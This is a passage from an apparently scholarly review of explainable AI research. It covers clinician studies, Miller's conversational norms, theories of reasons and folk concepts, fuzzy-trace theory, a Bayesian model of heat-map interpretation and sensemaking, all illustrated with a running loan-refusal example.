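Fourteen clinicians from one hospital then took part in co-design sessions, in which future users help develop a system. The clinicians were between 24 and 29 years old and had worked for 2.9 years on average, including about two months in intensive care. In sessions of about 30 minutes, each diagnosed one or two patients while thinking aloud. They could use as much of the dashboard as they liked, though the researchers sometimes prompted them to consider a particular feature.

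Most of the clinicians deliberately avoided the AI's prediction at first. One wanted to form his own list of possible diagnoses "instead of being influenced by system prediction". After reaching a hypothesis, they looked at the predicted risks or the attributions for alternatives. When a risk was higher than they expected, they tended to check the patient's readings themselves. Only one clinician began with the predicted risks. He did this in his second case, after the system had been right about the first, and got the diagnosis wrong. Wang and colleagues see this as flawed backward reasoning. It could equally be over-reliance after a good first impression of the AI, an effect that other researchers have demonstrated.

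The clinicians had little interest in some of the planned explanations. They didn't want past patients ranked by overall similarity, because they didn't trust the basis of the score. They preferred to compare the details of patients with similar complaints and vital signs, whatever the diagnosis. Some found the long counterfactual rules tedious, although one skimmed them for anything unexpected. Another found counterfactual reasoning useful for ranking possible diagnoses, even though nobody can change a patient's history.

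The clinicians also asked for raw data that the researchers hadn't planned to include, such as case notes, physical examinations and ECGs, even if the model hadn't used them. One said she couldn't diagnose a patient from vital signs alone, so she wouldn't really trust the system.

They also wanted to see related features together. One clinician thought it contradictory that systolic and diastolic blood pressure pushed the risk of a heart attack in opposite directions. Such an explanation can still describe a model correctly. If the gap between the two readings matters, the model has to add one and subtract the other, as the model in an earlier example subtracted the effect of age. Showing the two readings as a pair would make this much easier to see.

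Their third request was for base rates among similar patients, such as those of the same age or with the same symptoms. These are more informative than overall rates but easier to misuse. Suppose 10% of all patients have a disease, and low blood pressure is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. About 31% of patients with low blood pressure then have the disease. A doctor who starts from 31% and counts the low blood pressure again as new evidence would arrive at 64%. The display therefore has to specify which findings the rate already includes. A narrower group also contains fewer patients, which makes its rate less reliable.

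The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the explanations improved diagnoses or reduced bias. Clinicians who avoided the prediction might have done so with any interface, and thinking aloud in front of researchers may have made them more careful. The study also can't show how common a behaviour is. Even if the 14 participants had been a random sample, finding one who reasoned backward would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from under 1% to about a third.

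Such a study is better at finding problems and unmet needs. One clinician's confusion about blood pressure shows that the display can confuse, and designers can learn from the wish for case notes however many doctors share it. To find out whether showing findings first leads to better diagnoses, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to one order or the other and include cases where the model is wrong. Wang and colleagues left erroneous predictions and explanations out of their study. Controlled experiments on designs that support abduction or hypothesis testing came later.

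### Explaining as exploration

The clinicians moved back and forth between hypotheses and data, and often returned to the original readings. Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, argue that explanation is this kind of activity. They start from a common way of writing abduction as a single inference:

1. D is a collection of facts.
2. H would, if true, explain D.
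3. No other hypothesis explains D as well as H does.
4. Therefore, H is probably true.

The scheme doesn't show where the hypotheses come from. They depend on knowledge outside the premises. For example, an applicant would be unlikely to suspect the missed payment without knowing that lenders care about payment records. The conclusion also can't be better than the best hypothesis considered.

Peirce himself described abduction as an exploration that takes time. Hoffman and colleagues gather his remarks into five steps, which a loan officer might go through as follows:

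1. Observe something surprising. The system has refused a customer in the top income band.
2. Generate possible explanations. The cause might be the missed payment, the short time in the job or an error in the records.
3. Judge their plausibility. Other customers with one missed payment have had loans, so the missed payment is probably not enough on its own.
4. Settle on one. The combination of the missed payment and the short time in the job seems most likely.
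5. Extend it and keep testing. The officer enters invented applicants, and finds that one year in the job brings approval here but not for someone in the lowest income band.

From this they conclude that explanation is an activity, usually an interactive one in which the system may also question the user, and not a property of statements, images or displays. This differs from most of the definitions discussed so far. Chazette and colleagues, for example, define explainability by information that enables an addressee to understand, and a good letter can contain that information. On the exploratory view, the letter is at best material to use in explaining. Hoffman and colleagues think that systems which "spoon feed" explanations to users may have some value, but that it will always be limited.

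Hoffman and colleagues want tools that help people discover when the AI works well, when it doesn't, and why, whereas the intensive-care tool helped doctors form hypotheses about a patient. They complain that most explanations cover only one output and don't let users explore the AI's limits. They also recommend letting users share their discoveries, so that one officer's finding about new employees could help the whole bank.

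The support for this argument comes from theory and from research on experts and students. The five steps resemble established psychological models of how people make sense of confusing situations, and teachers have had some success in training related skills. In one training tool, learners list several hypotheses and the evidence for and against each. Hoffman and colleagues also say their analysis explains why some explainable AI projects succeed more than others, but they don't compare any projects' results.

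Exploration takes time, which a doctor in an emergency may not have, and it isn't always necessary. Peirce wrote that a hypothesis can come "like a flash", and Hoffman and colleagues connect this with experts who recognise a situation and act without comparing alternatives. When people do compare explanations, finding the best one can be very hard. Bylander and others proved that, in a formal version of the problem, finding a plausible, complete and economical explanation is intractable in general. People and programs therefore have to stop at an explanation that is good enough, and a tool for exploring can't guarantee that they will find the right one.

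### How much depends on two systems of thinking

In the framework, many errors come from fast thinking, and slow thinking should correct them. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) reject this account of diagnosis in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*. After reviewing the evidence, they claim that both kinds of thinking produce errors because doctors lack access to the right knowledge. They also regard the two kinds of thinking as consequences of the knowledge a doctor retrieves, not as independent processes. The dispute isn't settled. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), responding to an earlier version of this argument, says there is substantial evidence against it.

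Psychologists have also revised the general theory. According to *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, people under time pressure or mental load give only slightly fewer analytical answers than usual. When they can reconsider, most of their final analytical answers are the ones they gave at first. So people often reach the "slow" answer quickly. *Old Wine in a New Bottle* reports that some researchers go further and argue that a single theory can cover intuitive and deliberate thinking.

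Some of the framework's remedies depend on this theory less than others. Base rates and prototypes provide knowledge, so they could help even if ignorance is the main cause of error, and so could attributions that bring a forgotten diagnosis to mind. The premortem and the instruction to look at findings first add no medical knowledge. They work only if doctors already know enough to use the extra thought, so they won't lead an inexperienced doctor to a disease he or she has never heard of.

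People may not carefully read explanations meant to correct their reasoning errors. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) notes that developers assume users will analyse everything in an explanation, but users often take shortcuts. One shortcut is to treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. A counterfactual meant to raise doubts about a prediction could therefore increase trust in it.

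### Untested pathways and missing goals

Each pathway from a bias to a display depends on four assumptions. The bias must cause errors in practice, the habit recommended to doctors must reduce those errors, a display must work as well as the habit, and doctors must use the display. If each assumption had an independent 80% chance of being true, there would be a 41% chance that all four were true.

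Some of the early links are uncertain even without AI. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of emergency care outside hospitals, lists representativeness and premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early) among the less studied biases. It calls for research into how they affect decisions and how to reduce the resulting errors. *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making* reviewed 37 papers and found that AI explanations can reduce some biases and make others worse. For example, a vivid prototype of a rare disease might correct a false resemblance but lead the doctor to overestimate how common the disease is.

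The pathways still have an advantage over choosing a method for its popularity, because each yields a prediction that an experiment could refute. Later work has tried to start from such experiments. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* links explanations to several mental mechanisms, including intuition, logical effort and awareness of bias, and builds on a preregistered review of experimental studies.

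The pathways also use facts about the model as if they were evidence about the patient. Haufe and colleagues' warning about suppressor variables, such as age in the blood-pressure example, is especially relevant here because the framework encourages doctors to infer causes from attributions.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only a few of more than 50 known heuristics and leave out some purposes of explanation, such as holding an organisation accountable, detecting bias in a model or justifying a decision as a good one. Their framework also omits the social side of explaining, such as argument and dialogue, although it recommends contrastive explanations, which people expect from one another in conversation. It may have little relevance to AI that works like a sensor, for example by counting objects in a picture, because users may only want to find faults in the model.

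The lender could therefore use the framework to help a loan officer reach a decision. It would be much less useful to the bank's auditor checking whether the formula treats applicants fairly, or to a refused applicant who wants the bank to justify its decision.

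## Designing explanations on the way people explain to one another

Wang and colleagues start from one person reasoning about evidence, whereas a refused applicant is asking somebody else a question and expecting an answer. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) argues that developers should model such answers on the ones people give each other. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Developers of explainable AI rarely drew on this work and mostly trusted their own intuitions about good explanations. In Miller's view, the experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge what would help a layperson.

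### Why listeners rely on conversational norms

The strongest argument for following human norms of explanation is that listeners draw conclusions from them, so an explainer who ignores them can mislead people without saying anything false. The philosopher Paul Grice described how people in a cooperative conversation expect each other to say only what they have grounds to believe, to say as much as the other person needs and no more, to keep to what is relevant, and to be clear. If a bank's letter mentions a fact, the applicant will therefore assume that the fact matters.

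Miller describes an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger that shows the effect of assuming that everything we are told is relevant. They told participants that a student called David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grades. Participants who also received irrelevant details about David made less extreme predictions. In a follow-up, this effect disappeared when participants were told that the details had been picked at random. A chart of 20 accurate feature attributions could mislead in the same way. If two of the features decided the case, readers may give them too little weight because they assume that the other 18 matter too.

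### Miller's four findings

The first finding is that people want contrastive explanations. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't name the alternative. Miller calls the actual outcome the fact and the alternative the foil. According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

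Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a category. The describers mentioned more features, while the explainers picked out the ones that set the categories apart. Designers should find out which alternative the user has in mind (the foil) and report only the differences, because two complete explanations leave the comparison to the user. If the user doesn't name a foil, Miller suggests comparing the case with a normal one.

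People also select one or two causes from many. By one count, a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident contains over 20 events and 30 causes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked participants to imagine being a relative of the victim and to complete an "if only" sentence about how he could have survived. Participants tended to imagine a different route if he had taken an unusual one home, and more often a different time if he had left early. People also favour causes that somebody intended or could have controlled. Designers should therefore give one or two causes and prefer unusual ones, since the user probably takes the ordinary ones for granted.

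Selecting a cause can also assign blame. Samland and Waldmann described a department in which assistants may take pens from a cupboard but professors may not. When a professor and an assistant took the last two pens, participants rated the professor's action as a cause of the shortage more than three times as highly as the assistant's. The participants seem to have understood "cause" as "responsible". A lender that names only the missed payment may seem to blame the applicant.

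Miller also found that causes explain better than probabilities. A student who asks why they got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got the same mark. In an experiment by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, participants could explain a patient's symptoms by one disease or by several. They tended to prefer the single disease unless the figures made the combination much more likely. The design rule is to name what caused the output, and to give a statistic only with its cause.

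The explanations people choose in this experiment may not be the ones that help them. A doctor who prefers a diagnosis of one disease when two together are more likely is making a mistake. The base rates that Wang and colleagues recommend can help correct it, but they can't explain why a lender refused an applicant's loan. Miller also suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get people to take some positive action. A lender could use the same argument to justify explanations that discourage appeals.

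The last finding is that explaining is social, so a good explanation depends on what the other person already knows. Slugoski and others gave participants a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to a partner. Some participants thought the partner knew about George, some thought the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight, and some thought the partner knew about neither. They chose causes they expected the partner not to know. A system should therefore keep track of what the user knows and let the user reply. Miller stresses that this applies to pictures and interactive displays as well as to text.

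Developers have begun to build systems that explain AI through conversation. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) presents one that can discuss an existing explanation freely with people who aren't AI experts. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a language model matches each question to a suitable explanation method. The method supplies the facts, which reduces the risk that the model will invent them. The researchers used interviews to study whether this is enough to correct people's misunderstandings. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) objects that much of this work treats conversation as a way to deliver explanations, when timing, tone and the repair of misunderstandings also affect how people interpret them.

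### The refusal rewritten

Suppose the lender currently sends this letter:

> Your score was 3, and we approve scores of 4 or more. Your income added 6 points, your missed payments subtracted 3, and your years in your job added 0. We refuse 83% of applicants who started their job this year.

(The percentage assumes equal numbers of applicants with each combination of inputs.) The applicant has asked why a colleague with the same salary and one missed payment got the loan. Under the four rules, the lender could reply:

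> Your colleague has been in the job for two years, and you started this year. One year would have been enough for you. Is there anything else you would like to know?

The new letter answers the question about the colleague, gives one cause and no percentage, leaves out the income that the applicant already knows about, and invites a reply. It also leaves out the missed payment, in line with the rules, because the colleague has missed a payment too. But the missed payment is part of this applicant's sufficient reason, and they may want to dispute it. The lender can use the foil to decide what to say first, but should not rely on it to decide what to leave out. The letter should therefore add, "With no missed payments, you would have got the loan today."

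### Malle's theory of reasons

Unlike the lender's formula, which only adds numbers, robots and other systems can appear to act with a purpose, and people explain purposeful behaviour differently. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around. Viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities.

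Miller considers Bertram Malle's theory the most complete account of how people explain behaviour. According to Malle, people distinguish intentional from unintentional behaviour. For unintentional behaviour they simply give a cause, such as that a loan officer refused an application because she clicked the wrong button. For intentional behaviour they have three options:

- A reason explanation gives the beliefs and desires on which the person acted. The officer believed that the applicant couldn't repay the loan, and she wanted to avoid a loss.
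- A causal-history explanation gives the background to those reasons. The officer trained at a very cautious bank.
- An enabling-factor explanation gives what made the action possible. The officer had the authority to decide alone.

The wording of a reason can also show whether the speaker accepts it as fact. "She refused because he had missed a payment" suggests that the speaker agrees he had missed one, while "She refused because she thought he had missed a payment" leaves open whether he had. An automated letter can make the same distinction without mentioning anyone's beliefs. For example, "Our records show a missed payment" lets the applicant know that they could dispute the record.

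In 2017, Maartje de Graaf and Malle proposed that machines should explain themselves in this way. They argued that people already treat artificial agents as having human-like traits, and so will expect the kind of explanation they get from people. Thellman and de Graaf restate the proposal in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*. They write that a robot should explain its intentional actions by reasons, in the language of beliefs and desires, and its accidents by causes, so it must be able to distinguish intentional actions from accidents. It also has to refer to objects in terms that people recognise, select the relevant reasons and explain at the right moment, and they list these tasks among the open problems.

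The proposal is easiest to carry out for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that store explicit beliefs and goals and can report them. Broekens and others compared three explanations such an agent could give for an action: its goal, the condition that made it possible, or the next action. People preferred the goal when a single action could achieve it. When the action was part of a longer sequence, they found it more valuable to hear the next action as well.

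### What explanation methods leave people to guess

Most classifiers don't store beliefs or goals, but people may still infer them from an explanation. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, examine what people are likely to assume. They call an explanation successful if the system's further behaviour doesn't contradict what the person understood from it. On this view, faithfulness helps an explanation succeed but isn't strictly necessary.

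Jacovi and colleagues describe four elements that people use to understand behaviour, which they illustrate with a self-driving car that hits a wall:

- The internal representation is how the system represents the world. The car's software represents the speed limit as 50 km/h.
- The representation causes are what led to that representation. The sign says 20 km/h, but debris covers the camera.
- External causes affect the outcome without affecting the representation. A hidden bump throws the car off the road.
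- The contrast case is what would have happened otherwise. With a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly.

They then map common explanation methods onto these elements:

| Method | What it supplies | What it can leave out | What people may guess wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | Contrast case | Representation and its causes | Which similarity mattered |
| Influence functions, which find training examples that affected an output | Contrast case and causes | Representation | What the model learned from the example |
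| Feature attribution, such as LIME and SHAP | Causes | Representation and, for text, the contrast case | How the model interprets the highlighted input |
| Concept attribution, which looks for human concepts inside a model | Representation | Causes and, for some methods, the contrast case | What in the input triggered the concept |
| Generated text | Representation | Causes and contrast case | The same as for concept attribution |

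For example, a model might rate the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and an attribution might highlight "Mexican". Readers can't tell whether the model treats the word as a country or as a type of food. If they guess wrong, they will mispredict how it responds to "Best Indian" or "Best fish".

Concept attribution can show which concept a model detected, but not what in the image it detected as that concept. It might show that a model detected whiskers in a photo of a cat, and people would assume that it detected the cat's whiskers. The model may instead have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers, and would then make the same mistake in photos with grass but no whiskers. Generated text such as "because it has whiskers" sounds more informative but doesn't identify what the model detected as whiskers either.

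Jacovi and colleagues recommend including all the relevant elements in an explanation and letting people test their guesses on further cases. A short sentence can include one element of each kind and still follow Miller's advice to select one or two causes, as in "The car read a 20 sign as 50 because of debris on its camera, and with a clean camera it would have slowed down."

The harder problem is that many neural networks don't represent things in symbols that match human concepts, as Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge. A developer may therefore have nothing accurate to fill the gap in an explanation. The map is also a conceptual analysis with an imaginary recipient, so it predicts misunderstandings but doesn't show how often they occur.

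### Levels from reaction to culture

Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, agree with Miller that explanation is a conversation. But they don't want to take levels of explanation from human psychology, because AI systems make decisions differently from people. They adapt a scale from research on animal behaviour, which separates a monkey that automatically raises the alarm at a snake from one that acts on a desire for fruit. For a self-driving car, the levels could produce these explanations:

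| Level | What the explanation covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | The system's response to its immediate inputs | "I detected an obstacle on the left." |
| Disposition | Its goals, beliefs or memories | "I wanted the right lane because my exit was close." |
| Social | Its model of what others think or intend | "The pedestrian seemed about to cross." |
| Cultural | What it has determined others expect of it | "Drivers here expect me to let them merge." |

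A further meta-explanation would describe how the system produced its explanation.

The lender's formula can give only reactive explanations. Dazeley and colleagues consider it nearly meaningless to ask an ordinary classifier about its motives, since it has none beyond making a prediction. Asking about motives makes more sense when a system weighs its main goal against safety or ethical rules, because users then need to know which prevailed.

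One of their examples also shows how a human-sounding explanation could mislead. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, they listed explanations that such a car might give, including that it believed the person was giving way, though they don't claim that this is what happened. Preliminary findings they cite indicate that the system detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to brake hard. Its developers had not enabled emergency braking because they wanted to avoid erratic driving. An explanation about the car's beliefs would have sounded natural but hidden the developers' decision.

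### From human explanations to machine explanations

There is good evidence that people explain things to each other in the ways Miller describes. Designing AI on this basis also assumes that people expect the same of machines, and that meeting these expectations helps them.

Some evidence supports the assumption about expectations. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), participants rated explanations that gave a car's purpose significantly higher than counterfactual ones, whether the car drove itself or had a human driver. The more purpose participants saw in an explanation, the more trustworthy they tended to find it. But people can trust an explanation that doesn't help them predict what the car will do. Researchers have since tested contrastive explanations in experiments, and Miller has proposed systems that help people examine their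 own hypotheses.

Users' requests also differ from the norms. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber argue that people who are merely curious often ask why something happened without a foil in mind, and want an unbroken chain of causes. Miller reports a study of song recommendations in which Kulesza and others found that explanations that were both correct and complete gave users the best understanding of the system, although they took more effort. The clinicians in Wang and colleagues' study asked for more raw data rather than a shorter selection.

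Even when explaining human actions, people don't always prefer to give reasons. Nobody intends to fail, so people tend to explain failed actions by mechanisms or missing conditions instead of intentions. Users often want an explanation because an AI system has made a mistake, and in those cases following the human norm would favour a mechanical explanation.

Talking about a machine's beliefs and intentions can also create false expectations. Thellman and de Graaf describe an online experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a person moving a ball from one cup to another while a robot looked away. 19% explained the robot's behaviour by saying it believed the person was deceiving it, although such robots arguably have no beliefs about other minds. These participants were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation. Jacovi and colleagues report that even computer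 science students attribute human-like mental powers to AI, and that explanations in natural language strengthen this tendency.

Attributing reasons to a system can also draw attention away from the people responsible for it. For example, "The system wanted to avoid defaults" attributes the bank's goal to its system. An applicant who asks why a missed payment lowers their score by three points needs to know why staff chose that penalty.

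Jacovi and colleagues reply that people attribute mental states to AI whether or not this is philosophically justified, so designers have to account for it. Designers can adapt the system to people's assumptions, correct them by telling people what the system can do, or try to remove them by showing that the system has no mind. Miller points out that everyday talk of beliefs and desires may not describe the true causes of human behaviour either, and accepts that the four findings won't suit every application.

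It is also unclear how literally people mean it when they attribute beliefs to robots. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes that few studies of human-robot interaction are designed to test whether people believe that robots really have minds. One possible reason is that, under one interpretation of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, attributing beliefs is just a tool for predicting behaviour and works whether or not the beliefs exist.

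These replies are most convincing when prediction is all that matters. They are less convincing for trust and blame, because someone could predict a robot's movements perfectly and still negotiate with it differently after concluding that it knows about a deception. Miller's rules about contrast and relevance avoid this problem because they depend on the listener's mind, not the machine's. An explanation of the lender's formula can follow them without anyone pretending that the formula has beliefs.

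## Predicting what a person will infer from an explanation

A designer can use Miller's rules to decide what to put in a letter, but not to calculate what the applicant will conclude from it. Some researchers want to judge explainability by that conclusion. They think an explanation works if it brings a person's beliefs about the AI closer to what the AI does. Designing such explanations therefore requires a model of the person as well as of the AI.

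### Gist and verbatim detail

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), the companion to NIST's four principles, takes such a model from fuzzy-trace theory. According to this psychological theory, people form several mental representations of the same information in parallel, rather than deriving the gist from the detail. The verbatim representation keeps the detail, such as "a 6.1342% chance of rain". A gist, such as "essentially no chance of rain", is the simple meaning that people find in the information using what they already know. When people make decisions, they prefer the least precise representation that still makes a meaningful distinction.

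Getting a good gist from numbers requires understanding what they mean, not just rounding them. Broniatowski imagines several programs that classify online accounts as malicious or harmless. One is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%, so a novice would prefer the first. An expert knows that 52.4% is barely better than tossing a coin, and that reversing every answer from the second program would make it right 73.3% of the time.

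Broniatowski uses this theory to separate explainability from interpretability. An explanation describes how a model produced its output, and people judge it against the model's implementation. An interpretation gives the output a meaning in context, and people judge it against the system's purpose and their own goals and values. Broniatowski describes explanations as "closer to verbatim mental representations than interpretations are", but doesn't equate explanations with verbatim representations.

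For the refused applicant, an explanation in this sense could be:

> We multiplied your income band of 3 by 2, subtracted 3 for your missed payment and added 0 for your years in the job. Your score is 3, and we approve scores of 4 or more.

An interpretation could be:

> We lend to people who seem likely to keep up their repayments. You have missed a payment and only just started your job, so we can't be confident enough yet. You were close, and one year in the job would have been enough.

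The categorical gist, "refused", is the same for this applicant as for the one who scored −4, but the ordinal gist, "close", distinguishes them.

Broniatowski uses "interpretable" differently from Rudin, who calls a model interpretable if its form is suitably constrained. Broniatowski objects that such models are readable mainly to people trained in data science and may not help anyone else make a decision. LIME and SHAP have a similar limitation, because the user must also interpret their scores.

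An interpretation can also include considerations that the model never used. In one of Broniatowski's examples, a model estimates from a patient's symptoms that the chance of a bacterial infection is 5–10%, and recommends against antibiotics. The interpretation also includes the possible side effects of antibiotics and the harm that unnecessary use could do to others. These are good reasons for the recommendation, but the model used only the symptoms. An interpretation can therefore be partly what Rosenfeld and Richardson call a justification.

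People also differ in which representation they use. Those who are good with numbers or enjoy mental effort tend to rely more on detail, while experts rely on gist in their own field. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of explainability or interpretability will suit everyone, although researchers might define one for the skills and personalities they expect in a given audience. Researchers do not yet know whether software can produce good interpretations or experts have to write them. In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (2025), Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues set out to measure these two properties with psychometric methods.

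Fuzzy-trace theory gives designers a reason to state the meaning of a result, but Broniatowski's report contains no procedure for calculating what meaning a given reader will take from a given letter.

### Comparing the AI's explanation with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, do offer a calculation. Their theory covers heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. It has three steps:

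1. Before seeing an explanation, people expect the AI to decide as they would.
2. For each answer the AI might have given, they consider which parts of the image they would have pointed to themselves.
3. They compare the AI's heat map with each of these imagined explanations, and shift their belief towards the answer whose explanation it resembles more.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, combines the steps. If the AI must have answered either A or B, then

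belief in A = prior(A) × fit(A) / [prior(A) × fit(A) + prior(B) × fit(B)]

The prior is the belief before the explanation. The fit measures how well the AI's heat map matches the person's own explanation for that answer:

fit = λ × e<sup>−λ(1 − similarity)</sup>

Similarity runs from 0 for maps that don't overlap to 1 for maps with the same pattern. The number λ determines how quickly the fit falls as the maps diverge. Yang and colleagues chose this exponential form because the psychologist Roger Shepard had found that people generalise from one thing to another in roughly this way.

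Suppose a photograph shows a toaster and a quill, and someone has to guess whether the AI labelled it "toaster" or "quill". They think "toaster" is 70% likely. To explain the label "toaster" they would mark only the toaster, and to explain "quill" only the quill. The AI's heat map gives the quill a value of 1, the toaster 0.75 and the background 0.

To find the similarity, multiply the two maps' values part by part, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both maps. A map's length is the square root of the sum of its squared values, which is 1.25 for the AI's map and 1 for each of the person's. The similarity is therefore 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6 for "toaster" and 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 for "quill". Take λ = 5 for illustration. The λ at the front of the formula cancels out, which leaves:

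| | Toaster | Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Similarity | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| e<sup>−5(1 − similarity)</sup> | 0.135 | 0.368 |
| Prior × fit (without λ) | 0.095 | 0.110 |
| Belief after the heat map | 46% | 54% |

The person now slightly favours "quill". With λ = 1, the same heat map would have raised their belief in "quill" only from 30% to 34%.

The formula implies that an accurate heat map can be useless. If the choice is between two breeds of dog, most people would probably mark the same dog for both answers. The two similarities would then be equal, and the heat map wouldn't change anyone's mind.

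### The experiment with 89 photographs

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs. The image classifier ResNet-50 had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants saw two possible labels for each photograph and guessed which one the AI had chosen. One label was correct. The other was the AI's wrong answer or, if the AI was right, a label it was likely to confuse with the correct one.

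A control group of 41 people guessed without heat maps, and their average answers served as the priors. Another 65 people marked the regions that were important for the correct label, and 72 marked those for the other label. The researchers used these data to predict the guesses of 46 people who saw the heat maps, fitting only λ to those people's answers.

The control group expected the AI to be right on 73% of the photographs, but it was right on only 34%. This is consistent with the first step of the theory, since people find such photographs easy. When the AI was wrong, the heat maps raised the share of correct guesses from 33% to 47%. When the AI was right, the share fell slightly, from 86% to 83%. On 33 of the 89 photographs, people guessed worse with the heat map than without it.

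Across the photographs, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's success at guessing the AI's answer, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. This was the only analysis the researchers hadn't preregistered. The correlation also makes the theory look stronger than it is, because the predictions start from the control group's answers, which already show many of the photographs on which people misjudge the AI.

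The preregistered comparisons are more informative. For each of the 89 photographs, the researchers fitted λ on the other 88 and predicted the answers for the one left out. The full theory's mean squared error was 0.014 lower than that of a version with only the priors, 0.015 lower than that of a version whose curve doesn't fall steadily as similarity falls, and 0.005 lower than that of a version with a cruder pixel-by-pixel comparison. These differences are statistically significant but small for answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

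The theory also describes an average person. The researchers excluded people whose drawings differed most from everyone else's, which removed 95 of the 160 people who drew for the correct label. Their preregistered rule, which would have excluded even more people, gave similar results. The theory can therefore predict how a group will divide between two answers, but the experiment doesn't show that it can predict what a particular person will infer.

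The priors and drawings can be reused, so a developer with a new method for making heat maps could use the same photographs to estimate its effect without recruiting anyone.

### Explanations for someone who doesn't know the task

The participants only had to predict the AI's output, whereas a loan officer also has to judge whether it is right. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations can help with this only if people have relevant knowledge of the task. They distinguish between the true answer (who would repay), the model's answer (whom it approves) and the model's errors (where the two differ). Loan officers mainly need to understand the true answer. Applicants may care more about the model's answer, and especially its errors, because they want to know how to appeal.

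Existing methods derive an explanation from the model alone, so it contains no information about the true answer beyond what the model has. Chen and colleagues assume that the model's output is the best prediction it can make. Under this assumption, someone who knows nothing about the task can't improve on the prediction by learning how the model made it, so they should follow it. A person and an AI together can therefore outperform both the person alone and the AI alone only if the person contributes some knowledge.

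Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who has to sort articles by topic without understanding any human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with sport, but it can't tell whether the article is about sport.

A person who knows the task can use an explanation to check whether the model relied on relevant information and used it sensibly. Suppose a loan officer knows that a fault at another bank has created false records of missed payments. If an explanation mentions the applicant's missed payment, the officer would remember to check that record.

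Explanations may also add to people's knowledge. One model for detecting fake hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of deception, because the fakes were all about hotels in Chicago and people who invent a stay are less likely to name a particular street or neighbourhood. Someone who worked out this reason from the explanations would have learned something about fake reviews.

The proof covers people who must choose between two answers. An officer who can also refer cases to a colleague could use explanations to identify close cases, such as one with a score of 3 against a threshold of 4, and refer them without knowing much about lending.

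Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people, though they state that it doesn't directly validate their theorems. Participants guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a made-up model that highlighted either age or education. For 106 of them, the researchers replaced the names of these features with "A" and "B". This group agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the names.

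The researchers then looked at 70 people in the second group who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the model's prediction fitted these beliefs, they agreed with it 90.7% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.6% if it highlighted age. When the prediction went against their beliefs, they agreed only 22–25% of the time. Agreement therefore depended mostly on what people already thought about the answer, and the explanation changed it by about seven percentage points. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that anyone made better decisions.

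### Sensemaking

Task knowledge is only part of what people bring to an explanation. Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, argue that improving explanations will never be enough, because understanding also depends on the person's situation. They draw on the organisational theorist Karl Weick's account of sensemaking, the process by which people find meaning in events, especially surprising ones. Weick gives it seven properties, and Kaur and colleagues turn each into a claim about explanations. The examples from the lender are illustrations:

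| Property | Claim | Possible effect at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | People accept the explanation that supports a positive view of themselves | An applicant who feels reliable blames the short time in the job, not the missed payment |
| Social context | The same explanation works differently in different social settings | An officer who must defend refusals to a manager looks for different reasons from one who decides alone |
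| Retrospection | Explaining before people have had time to reflect harms their understanding | An officer who sees the AI's reasons first doesn't look for others |
| Enactment | The order of explanations matters | An officer who studies the formula first sees each applicant in its terms |
| Ongoing activity | Emotions caused by an interruption change what people understand | After an angry phone call, an officer notices the system's failures |
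| Extracted cues | Highlighting different parts leads to different conclusions | An applicant sees "missed payment" in bold and overlooks the advice about waiting a year |
| Plausibility | People who have a plausible explanation stop looking for the accurate one | An applicant settles for "My income must be too low" |

The last property could be dangerous in medicine. Kaur and colleagues describe a system that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, partly from marks at the edges of the image that are unrelated to the disease. A heat map would reveal this. But a radiologist might decide that the patient had coughed and moved during the X-ray, and accept the result.

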